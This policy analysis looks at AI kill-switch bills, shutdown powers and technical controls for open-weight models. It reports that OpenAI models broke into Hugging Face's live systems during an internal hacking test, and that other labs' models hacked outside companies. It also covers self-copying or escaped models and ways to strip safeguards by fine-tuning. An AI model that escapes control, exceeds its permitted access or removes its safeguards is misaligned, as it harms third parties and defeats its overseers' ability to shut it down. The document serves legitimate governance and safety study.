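The first case is a closed developer that earns $2 billion a year from models it runs on its own servers. It meets the conditions, and an order could stop those models for every user in the world. The order would not stop a copy of the weights outside the company's control, whether it was stolen or the model had copied itself. Stopping that copy would mean going to whoever controls the computers or network it is using. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that the party with technical control over a shutdown may not be the model's developer. They also warn that an escaped agent may require several broader measures and more coordination among those who carry them out.

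The bill authorises orders only to "the covered entity at issue", so it gives the Secretary no new power over an ordinary data centre or internet provider. Cutting a data centre's electricity is not a dependable alternative. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it quickly. They cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. They argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

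Suppose an open-weight developer spent $150 million on computing, published the weights and earned $40 million from its own hosted service. The model is large enough to be covered, but the company's revenue is far below the $500 million threshold, so the government could not issue an order against it. If the Secretary lowered that threshold by rule, an order could close the developer's hosted service, but other hosts would continue to offer the model and anyone with a downloaded copy could still use it. The bill does not limit coverage to American companies, so in principle the same rule could apply to Moonshot. But Moonshot is in Beijing, and the government could enforce an order only if the company had assets or business partners within the government's reach.

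The text leaves unclear whether an order could reach an American cloud company that hosts a foreign open-weight model. The company operates the model and offers it as a service, which satisfies two of the conditions. If revenue from all its expensive models counts together, a large cloud company that also resells closed models could easily meet the third. An order could then force it to stop serving K3, contrary to Lieu's general statement about open weights. If only revenue from K3 counts, no host could have qualified in 2026, the year Moonshot released the model.

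Even on the wider reading, the order would apply only to that host. K3 was available from seven providers on the day its weights came out. If seven independent hosts each earned $90 million a year from one open model, none would meet the threshold through that model alone, although a closed developer with the same $630 million in total sales would. Customers cut off by one host could switch to another, often by changing little more than an address in their software. An audit of the first host would confirm only that it had complied, so anyone judging whether the order had worked would also have to check whether other hosts were still serving the model and whether their traffic had risen.

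For hosted open-weight models, a better order would name the model and bind every host within the government's jurisdiction, whatever its revenue. It would still not cover a private user who runs a downloaded copy at home, because that user doesn't offer the model to anyone else, earns nothing from it and probably falls under the exemption for personal use. A criminal using the model for profit would lose the exemption but would still not meet the conditions. The developer could not act on the government's behalf either, unless it had built in a limit that the user could not remove.

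### The break-in that the bill might not cover

The break-in at Hugging Face, which the sponsors cite as a reason for the bill, began during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. It involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that the company had not released. Lieu writes that they took tens of thousands of actions and several agents shared vulnerabilities and strategies with one another.

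The printed text of the bill is dated 13 July, so the drafters wrote the exclusion for testing before the public knew of the break-in. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, as PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reported. The exclusion was still in the bill when the sponsors introduced it on 23 July.

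Some exclusion of this kind is reasonable because developers deliberately try to provoke models into deceiving and disobeying, to find out whether they will. If every instance of deception or disobedience in such a test were a reportable incident that could lead to a shutdown, developers would have a reason to test less. But the exclusion raises a difficulty when a test has effects outside the test environment.

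OpenAI could argue that the exclusion protects it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* quotes the company's statement that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation", and an internal evaluation is structured testing in the ordinary sense. Tom's Hardware concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's live systems were not a controlled environment. But OpenAI seems to have the stronger argument, because the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define or confine to a controlled environment.

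If the government won that point, it would still need to show one of the four incidents. Loss of control is the obvious candidate, but Lieu himself describes the model as "just trying to finish its homework". A company could argue that the model pursued the intended goal by an unintended method. The government would have a stronger case relying on the models' escape, since the definition of loss of control mentions systems that alter safety restrictions without permission. It would also have to show that the Act covered the company, which is harder for an unreleased model if the conditions apply to each model separately.

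Only Congress could fix the exclusion, because the Secretary can use rules to revise the definitions of covered companies and systems but not of covered incidents. Congress could exclude only conduct confined to computers that the tester owns or has permission to test. Provoking deception in a laboratory would remain exempt, but the exemption would end when a model entered someone else's network. The change would also matter for the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, whose models hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests.

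An order also depends on knowing whose model to stop. In this episode, five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's. The developer of a closed model has records that can connect an attack to its own computers, but if the attack used a downloaded copy, there may be no company that could come forward.

### California's shutdown clause and Europe's recall power

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before training a model above a threshold of computing power and a cost of $100 million. The bill defined this as stopping the training, the model and any derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had narrowed the clause after open-source developers objected that they could not shut down other people's copies.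 An open-weight developer could therefore have met the shutdown requirement and still published its model, although the bill's other safety duties would still have applied.

SB 1047 also measured cost using average cloud prices at the start of training. It would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources of customers using enough computing to train a covered model. The AI Kill Switch Act has no equivalent, though SB 1047's requirement would not have reached most people running a downloaded copy, since running a model takes far less computing than training one.

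Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting in part that a threshold based on size and cost could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the federal bill. In September 2026 Newsom issued an executive order intended to help create an AI kill switch.

As written, the European Union's AI Act goes further. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could use these powers from 2 August 2026. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt the provider from Article 93.

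A provider can withdraw an open-weight model by removing its files from download sites, closing its own hosted service and no longer licensing new hosts. Recall is harder. The Act defines recall of an AI system as a measure that aims to return the system to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Someone who returns a file can still keep a copy, so the provider could do little more than ask known customers to delete theirs.

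Because the definition depends on what a measure aims to do, a provider might comply by making these efforts while thousands of copies continued to run. Lieu's comparison of shutdown orders with recalls of food, toys and cars also fits open weights poorly, because owners of a dangerous car usually want it repaired, while someone using a model to commit crimes has good reason to keep it.

### Objections and the sponsors' replies

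Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that current kill-switch proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act clearly gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but their criticism holds up well on the other two points. An order might cover one model or a company's whole range, and the incidents that would justify one include harmless mistakes but possibly not the break-in at Hugging Face.

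Lieu replies that the alternative is worse. When the Commerce Department's June directive led Anthropic to disable two models, he writes, the government was improvising with a trade law that had no defined thresholds and no options between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he argues. He describes his bill as graduated, with a shutdown only as a last resort.

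This is a strong argument for having a procedure, but the bill does less than he claims. It requires a proportionate response but doesn't require the Secretary to try milder measures first, and it leaves it to a later rule to specify which milder measures companies must be able to take. The bill might not have helped in June either, because the government was worried about a way around a model's safeguards, and discovering such a weakness is not one of the four incidents. Congressman Ted Lieu's office nevertheless presents the bill as a remedy for models with insufficient guardrails. To make it one, Congress would have to allow orders based on evidence of a serious and imminent risk, which would also give the Secretary much more discretion.

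The CyberScoop op-ed *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* criticizes the switch itself. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip of 1993 whose built-in access for the authorities proved to have a serious flaw within a year. The comparison is weak for hosted models, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, and the bill gives the government no direct connection to those servers. An intruder who gained control of the company's switch could do great damage, but that danger already exists.

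The op-ed is more persuasive about dependence on AI. As banks, power grids and water systems come to rely on AI agents, an order to stop one model could interrupt all of them. The bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on switches, but not when issuing an emergency order. Foreign customers may also hesitate to rely on a service that the US government can shut down. Some would probably switch to running open-weight models on their own machines, beyond the reach of a shutdown order.

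Lieu concedes that open-weight models are "a difficult problem", and he has not ruled out including them later in an "alert system". Requiring hosts to report serious incidents would be a modest start. The government would at least learn which model was involved and who else was serving it. Hosts have that information, unlike developers whose models have been downloaded.

### Where the bill stands

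The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was still before the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Otherwise, the bill lapses when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Its prospects may then improve. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, and he expects his party's control of the House to bring more hearings and votes on AI. Saxena (2026) reports in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* that Lieu said on 1 December that he would release a separate bill on safety testing and disclosure before the end of the year. That bill would set federal standards that states could strengthen. Feldgoise and colleagues also list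 a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House bill from Representative Thomas Kean among recent kill-switch proposals, so the next Congress may have several bills to choose from.

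## Building a limit into the weights or the chips

A shutdown order can stop a downloaded copy only if someone has already built a limit into the copy or the chip that runs it. The simplest option, publishing the weights with a program that checks the developer's server for permission before starting, would not work because the holder can run the weights with a different program. Training the model itself to stop on a signal is not much better, since the holder can retrain it.

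More serious proposals pursue three aims that people often confuse. The first is to publish a model that cannot do the dangerous thing at all. The second is to make misuse harder, so that an attacker must first put in money, time or expertise. The third is to stop a running copy after release, and only this is a kill switch in the ordinary sense.

| Method | What it can do | Can it stop a running copy? | Can anyone still download, run and modify the model? |
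|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Prevents some knowledge at release, and makes it dearer to add later | No | Yes |
| Training safeguards to resist removal | Makes misuse dearer, so far only slightly | No | Yes |
| Training in modules and withholding the dangerous one | Much the same as leaving the material out | No | Yes, without that module |
| Encrypting the weights | Keeps out people without a key | Yes, unless an unencrypted copy leaks | No |
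| Licences that the chip checks | Slows or stops the whole chip | Yes, on chips with the mechanism | Only on licensed chips, or on older ones |

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. The knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights, and further training can bring it out. Data filtering instead removes text containing that knowledge before training begins.

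O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They drew up a list of terms from 24,453 documents on the subject and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. A small classifier could then review the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training set, using less than 1% of the computing used in training. The strictest version skipped this review and discarded everything flagged, just over 8% of the main training set. The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering.

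The filtered models contained far less knowledge of the dangerous biology and lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. The team then tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (fragments of text). The models remained resistant, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much. Their attempt took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone able to do that could keep going for a week. They expect suitable text to be scarcer than computing time. The biology documents they used came from a research project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Filtering may therefore stop amateurs from gaining the capability but only make it more expensive for a team that includes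 biologists.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information the user supplies. When the researchers gave a filtered model the relevant passage, it answered questions about dangerous biology well. They argue that the model adds little, because a person who can find the passage can also read it. That argument is reasonable for one passage, but weaker for a model that can search hundreds of papers and combine what they contain.

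Later work suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing. When they removed whole documents, the factor was only about 30. The 7,000 figure shows how little medicine the model learned, not how much computing an attacker would need to restore that knowledge, since an attacker would train directly on medical text. Kimi K3 has more than 1,500 times as many parameters as this model, so the trend would have to continue far beyond the sizes tested to apply to it.

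Filtering works less well outside factual science. Casper and colleagues report that it does not durably remove simple tendencies such as toxic language, and that one attempt to apply it to OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They leave open whether it can separate offensive hacking from defensive security work. This is a serious gap, because the evidence of danger from open weights is strongest for cyberattacks, and a developer can hardly leave programming out of a general-purpose model.

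It would be better for a rule on filtering dangerous biology from training data to require that the model still fail a test of a named capability after independent testers have retrained it with a stated amount of text and computing. A rule that only told developers to filter would be easy to satisfy with a poor filter. Developers should also have to disclose what they removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that those who mentioned filtering in 2025 did not describe it precisely. Any such rule would cover only future models, since nobody can filter the training data of a finished one.

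### Making safeguards harder to undo

Other researchers accept that the model has the knowledge and try to make its refusals survive tampering. One technique, circuit breaking, trains the model so that a dangerous topic disrupts its internal processing and it produces nothing useful. O'Brien and colleagues found that this worked well until they retrained the model, even on harmless encyclopedia text, so a company adapting such a model for its own business could remove the protection by accident.

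*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test so far, subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models had been specially hardened against it. At least one kind of tampering raised each model's score for complying with harmful requests above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while reducing its general ability by no more than a tenth. The paper also cites a review of these defences by Casper's group. The review found that developers often reported resistance to thousands of steps of retraining or more, while outside testers found that the best defences held for several hundred, so a regulator should not accept the developer's own figure.

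Casper and colleagues conclude that practical methods can at best make harmful retraining "sufficiently onerous". The protection is weaker still when attackers share their work. Suppose, with invented figures, that removing the safeguards from a hardened model costs $50,000. If the first person to do it publishes the result, 1,000 others can download it for free. The same applies to a filtered model once someone has taught it the missing material and shared it.

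This sharing at least makes the failure visible. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count thousands of versions on Hugging Face whose safeguards people have deliberately removed, including hundreds derived from gpt-oss. A regulator could test the most popular ones and compare the results with what the developer promised. Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss hardening techniques and want developers to pay for better ones. That seems right as research policy, but a drafter should not treat today's techniques as a reason to permit a release that would otherwise be too dangerous.

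### Modular training

A model whose training data was filtered to remove virology is of little use to a vaccine laboratory, so a developer that also wants to serve the laboratory must train a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the company AE Studio, Anthropic and independent researchers, describes a way to get both models from one training run.

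The method adds small modules to the main network, one for each sensitive subject. The virology module always learns from training text about virology, while the main network learns from it only part of the time. When the text is general, the main network learns from it, sometimes with a random module switched on so that the network can work with or without one. As a result, knowledge of virology ends up mostly in the virology module. A developer could delete that module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for vetted customers.

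The researchers tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They measured success by a compute ratio, which is the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to match the altered model's performance on a subject. A ratio near 1 means the model has kept its knowledge of the subject, and a lower ratio means it has lost more. In a model of 800 million parameters, removing modules worked about as well as filtering and took one training run instead of five.

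Modular training did better than filtering when only half the training text was labelled by subject, with a compute ratio on removed subjects of 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. This is probably because once a module specialises in virology, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text. This advantage could matter more in practice than the saving in computing, because nobody can label the whole internet correctly. A developer that has good labels and only wants to publish a restricted model could use filtering instead.

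In the July statement published by Anthropic, Amodei called this research a promising way to make open-weight models safer. The researchers have so far tested only models of up to 5 billion parameters. Their attempt to restore a removed subject used about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they describe it as modelling a limited adversary. They measured how well the models predicted text, and do not know how the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The cybersecurity module learned from research papers, but breaking into networks also requires general programming skill, which stays in the main network.

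*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies a related technique to models with up to 32 billion parameters. The technique adds modules to a trained model to isolate unwanted behaviour, so the paper does not show whether the method can remove dangerous knowledge from a large model.

The developer would need to guard the withheld module. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module had about 49 million parameters, making it a small file, and switching it back on restored the model's ability in that subject to its normal level. If a module leaked, anyone with the published part could restore that ability. A rule that allowed release because a model had modular training should therefore require the developer to protect the module as carefully as a closed model and to have outsiders test the published part alone.

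### Weights that need a key

Unlike the methods described so far, encryption could give the developer control after release. The developer distributes encrypted weights, and the customer's computer decrypts them inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Before sending the decryption key, the developer asks for attestation, a signed report from the hardware showing that it is genuine and is running the approved program. If keys expire, the developer can stop a copy by not issuing a new key.

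Speed has been an obstacle because most of these protected areas are in general-purpose processors. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites tests in which graphics chips ran models about 12 times faster on average. Nvidia offers extensions meant to bring its chips inside the protection. In another design, DistilLock, an ordinary chip does most of the arithmetic on a disguised version of the model, and the protected area handles only authorisation.

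The arrangement depends on no holder ever extracting the unencrypted weights. Attackers with a machine in their own building can work on it for months, and a single success would produce a copy that needs no key. The failure would become apparent when that copy appeared online, and by then cancelling keys would affect only the customers who had obeyed the rules.

A model that needs a key is a closed model running on the customer's premises, not an open-weight one. A hospital could still keep its records in the building, but the developer could cut off its access, raise the price or forbid changes to the model. Researchers could not freely examine the weights. Özcan and colleagues suggest that in high-stakes fields some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes, and encryption would suit that arrangement. But a law requiring encryption for the most capable models would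 ban their open publication, and its drafters should defend it as a ban.

### Licences on the chip

A limit could instead be built into the chip, where it would apply to any model someone runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a small security processor on the chip that holds a signed certificate. An authority renews the certificate periodically, and if it expires, the chip slows down or stops. The chip doesn't need to be online. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), a licence contains an expiry date and a computing budget, and the chip checks both by itself.

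How quickly this would work as a kill switch depends on the length of the licence. Suppose licences last 90 days and a regulator stops renewing them for one company on 1 March. A chip renewed on 28 February would keep running until 29 May. A seven-day licence would shorten the wait to a week at most, but a week-long outage at the licensing authority would stop every chip in the scheme.

Such a licence stops all work on a machine, whether or not that work involves a dangerous model. *Resourced Authority* points out that a chip can measure only quantities, such as operations, tokens or running time, so people elsewhere have to judge whether there was any harm. An attack on a hospital and an authorised test of the hospital's defences may use the same amount of computing. A government could go further and require chips to run only approved weight files, but fine-tuning changes the file, so every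 adapted model would need a new approval.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes the fullest case for this approach to open weights. He argues that restricting access to models pushes people towards informal channels and unsupervised foreign providers. Advanced chips, unlike weight files, are physical objects that depend on very few companies, chiefly Nvidia for design and TSMC for manufacture. He favours a proposal called FlexHEG, which would put a tamper-proof enclosure around the chip and add a processor to check that agreed rules are followed. It could confirm, for example, that a training run had stayed below a certain size, and do so without revealing the model.

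His evidence that restrictions displace use is indirect. It includes chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited public AI tools, which says little about what people would do if a government restricted open weights. The argument about hardware does not depend on it, though, and he offers three specific rules to begin with:

- Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
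- The most capable models would run only in approved installations, which nobody could duplicate.
- Chips would check in at intervals, and a missed check would reduce what they could do without shutting them down at once.

Gomes writes that these rules would not restrict how anyone deploys a model. This is true of the record-keeping, but it seems false of the second rule, because a model that nobody can copy outside an approved installation is not open-weight. The second rule also could not be applied to K3, because unprotected copies already exist.

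Gomes acknowledges that chips already sold are a further difficulty. He compares the transition to the phasing out of ozone-destroying chemicals, in which governments regulated new production and tolerated a delay. The comparison works best for training, because frontier developers keep needing large numbers of new chips, while running a finished model takes far fewer. A dozen of Nvidia's H200 chips, on sale since 2024, have enough memory to hold K3's weights, and they will keep working for years without a licence. The scheme would cover Huawei's chips only if China joined. Licensing could therefore slow the training of future models well before it could stop a determined person from running existing ones.

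### Who could turn the chips off

Gomes takes seriously the objection that a mechanism for stopping criminals' computers could also be used against legitimate users such as newspapers. He cites warnings that governments could use chip controls to watch or shut down activity they find inconvenient, and that controls introduced for one purpose tend to spread to others. He also cites the researcher Lennart Heim, who observes that a remote off-switch could deter buyers even in allied countries. Those buyers might choose chips without one, and the scheme would lose the coverage it depends on.

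He proposes that no single government or company should be able to disable chips. Several parties would have to sign each order, as with the locks on some nuclear weapons. Independent auditors would see a tamper-evident log, the powers would lapse unless renewed, and civil society groups would have seats on the oversight body. These conditions are sensible, but they add to what engineers must build. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that no prototype exists for a related design in which several parties approve a training run, and that nobody has settled what happens when one of them fails to respond. It also quotes a description of remote enforcement through hardware as "highly speculative". Today's attestation was built for cloud security, and the paper finds a substantial though narrowing gap between it and a version that could withstand a state with physical access to the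 chip.

Attackers could turn the mechanism against the chips' owners. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises this objection even to a mandate that begins with tracking chips' location. With a licensing system, someone who stole the signing keys or blocked renewals could disable the computers of thousands of unrelated organisations. The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weak for a company's switch on its own servers but much stronger here, because the law would create a new power.

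With the Chip Security Act, Congress is close to requiring a way to detect whether exported AI chips have reached places where they are not allowed, though not a way to switch them off. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, exported chips would need a security mechanism, which could be software, hardware or periodic inspections. The Commerce Department would also study stronger mechanisms, including kill switches according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, and could require them later, perhaps four years after enactment.

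Supporters say the Act rules out kill switches. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the law may not be interpreted as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch". Read literally, the clause means only that the Act does not require a kill switch, not that the department is forbidden to impose one. FDD Action (2026), which also backs the bill, describes the March clause more strongly, as ensuring that required mechanisms do not affect how chips function. Anyone relying on the protection would need to check the enacted wording.

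The industry disputes whether even tracking is practical. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

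By 8 December the Act was part of the House's annual defence bill, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the bill within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). If the final text follows the March version, the first requirements will take effect around the end of 2027. They would help the government locate chips, but a chip's owner could still use it to run any downloaded model.

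## Controlling publication: bans, mandatory tests, export licences and free-speech law

Chip licences would take years to cover the machines already in use. Until then, a government that wants to keep a model's weights from the public with an order to a single company must act before the company publishes them. It can forbid the release, require tests first, or demand an export licence.

| | Ban above a threshold | Duty to test first | Export licence |
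|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training used more than a set amount of computing, or the model has a named capability | A developer plans to release a model above a threshold | A developer plans to send a controlled model to a foreign person or country |
| Who decides | The legislature draws the line and a regulator applies it | A government laboratory, a licensed assessor or the developer itself | In the United States, the Commerce Department |
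| Time allowed | None; the ban lasts until someone lifts it | Whatever the statute sets | Ordinarily 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president |
| After a bad result | The weights stay closed | Anything from a published report to a refusal | Commerce refuses, but the developer can still serve Americans |

### A ban above a threshold

As of December 2026, neither US federal law nor the EU's AI Act bans publishing the weights of models above a set threshold. A legislature that wanted such a ban would first have to choose what to measure.

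The number of arithmetic operations used in training is the easiest thing to measure. A common approximation multiplies six by the number of parameters the model uses at a time and by the number of text fragments in its training data. For example, a hypothetical model that uses 400 billion parameters at a time and trains on 50 trillion fragments needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer can calculate this before training starts, and a regulator can check it against records of chip use. But a model with half as many active parameters, trained on the same data, would need only 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is below the 10²⁶ threshold American drafters have favoured, yet the model might be nearly as dangerous. Better training methods and distillation also keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given ability.

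A capability threshold, such as completing an attack on a simulated company network without help, measures danger more directly than a compute threshold. But someone has to test the model, so the ban becomes a testing duty with automatic refusal for any model that reaches the threshold. A ban based on compute keeps the weights closed even if nobody has found anything wrong with the model, whereas a testing duty usually allows release unless someone has found a problem.

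A ban also needs a way to end, since it prevents little further harm once a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model. A regulator could compare each blocked model with the available open weights every three months to check whether the ban still works.

A ban on publication should cover any transfer of the weights to someone who has not agreed to protect them, with an exception for testers. If it covered only public download sites, a developer could send the file to 10,000 nominal partners, one of whom would soon leak it.

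### Voluntary reviews in the United States

Pre-release testing in the United States has so far relied on agreements with developers. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements almost two years earlier. An executive order in early June added a preview in which the government receives "covered models" before any other partner. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the preview is nominally voluntary and that the threshold for it is classified. A small open-weight developer without contacts in Washington could not look up whether its next model was covered.

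The reviews can have more force than the word "voluntary" implies. Steptoe reported that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations approved by the White House while officials worked out a formal process. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. Limited access works for a closed model because the company can widen, narrow or end it. An open-weight developer can do the same only until it releases the weights.

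The agreements also depend on a developer's willingness to wait. The British and American institutes issued their findings on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot released the model's weights, but neither had the power to delay the release.

### Amodei's proposal and the question of a refusal

Amodei's July proposal would require testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. His 2025 request to Congress was milder. Biometric Update reported that he wanted developers of powerful models to disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release. In its June statement, his company, Anthropic, supported letting a government block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

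A single rule for open and closed models would still affect them differently. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add a filter, restrict the service to vetted customers and try again. An open-weight developer has to change the weights, because any user can remove a filter supplied with them. This difference results from the developer's decision to release the weights, so it doesn't justify exempting open models. But the law should let a developer whose model fails the test for open release offer it as a hosted service if it passes the test for hosted services.

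The effect of a testing law also depends on what the evaluator can do with the result. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that under one proposal for mandatory CAISI testing before release, the agency could not block a model, and the developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that such a requirement is only as effective as CAISI's staffing and tools allow. A late result is still useful for a closed model because the company can act on it, but for open weights it can only be used to warn potential victims.

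### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put release duties into federal law, and those duties would grow with the size of the developer. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
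| Large | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register |
| Very large | Has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a government-licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months |

The bill handles open weights better than the AI Kill Switch Act in one respect. It lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" to a model, which can require a new risk assessment and public report. A company that had sold hosted access for months could not rely on its old report when it published the weights.

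But the developer may publish its report "concurrently" with the release. An official could read the report and find evidence that the model can help make a virus after people have already downloaded the weights, even though the company obeyed the law. A short amendment could require developers to publish the report 30 days before releasing any weights. The licensed assessors do not solve this problem, because they judge how a developer manages its risks over time, and the bill does not require their approval for each release.

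Assessors must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For open weights, they must estimate what strangers will do with the model for as long as copies exist. The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves some doubt about whether help from earlier open models counts as public. It covers help with weapons that is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from an earlier open model already is. But a separate exclusion for public information counts only sources other than AI models, which suggests the opposite. Congress should settle this, because the answer determines whether danger that builds up gradually across open releases can ever trigger the law.

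The thresholds create two further problems. The Under Secretary of Commerce who would administer the Act could raise them but not lower them, so if developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law. The bill also counts the original training together with later fine-tuning when applying the thresholds. On one reading, a hobbyist who spends $500 adapting a large open model has trained a frontier model and must publish a report or face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

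The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the release of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days after being served to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison.

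Such an order could keep weights closed if it were issued before their release. The bill also extends the order to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone with notice of it who acts together with them. A host with a contract from the developer might fall into the last group, but a stranger who had already downloaded and fine-tuned the weights almost certainly would not, even though the order "applies" to the resulting model.

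LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill, H.R. 9925, was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new session. If passed, it would also bar states from imposing new duties on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names safety statutes in California, New York and Illinois as the targets.

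### European duties on open models

The EU's AI Act already imposes binding duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties, but not for models with systemic risk.

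The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though the latter makes little sense once the weights are public. The Act's preamble calls for evaluation before a model first reaches the market, but the provider runs the tests and does not have to wait for the Commission's approval. If the results are bad, the Commission can use the powers of restriction and recall described earlier, which for open weights are most useful before the upload.

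The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. This exempts a hobbyist with $500 from a provider's obligations, but also someone who spends $500 removing the safeguards and republishing the result.

### What a pass can mean

Hedlin notes that users can often easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Testers therefore have to examine the most dangerous version a capable attacker could produce, as Tse and colleagues recommend, and give it the tools an attacker would have. Even then, they can report only what they failed to achieve with a given amount of money, data and time.

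The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack each time it tries. In ten independent test runs, there is about a 60% chance that every attack will fail and the model will appear safe. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. If testers see no success in ten runs, they can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 26%. Lowering that limit to 3% would take about 100 runs. This is a good reason for a statute to specify how many runs a test must include.

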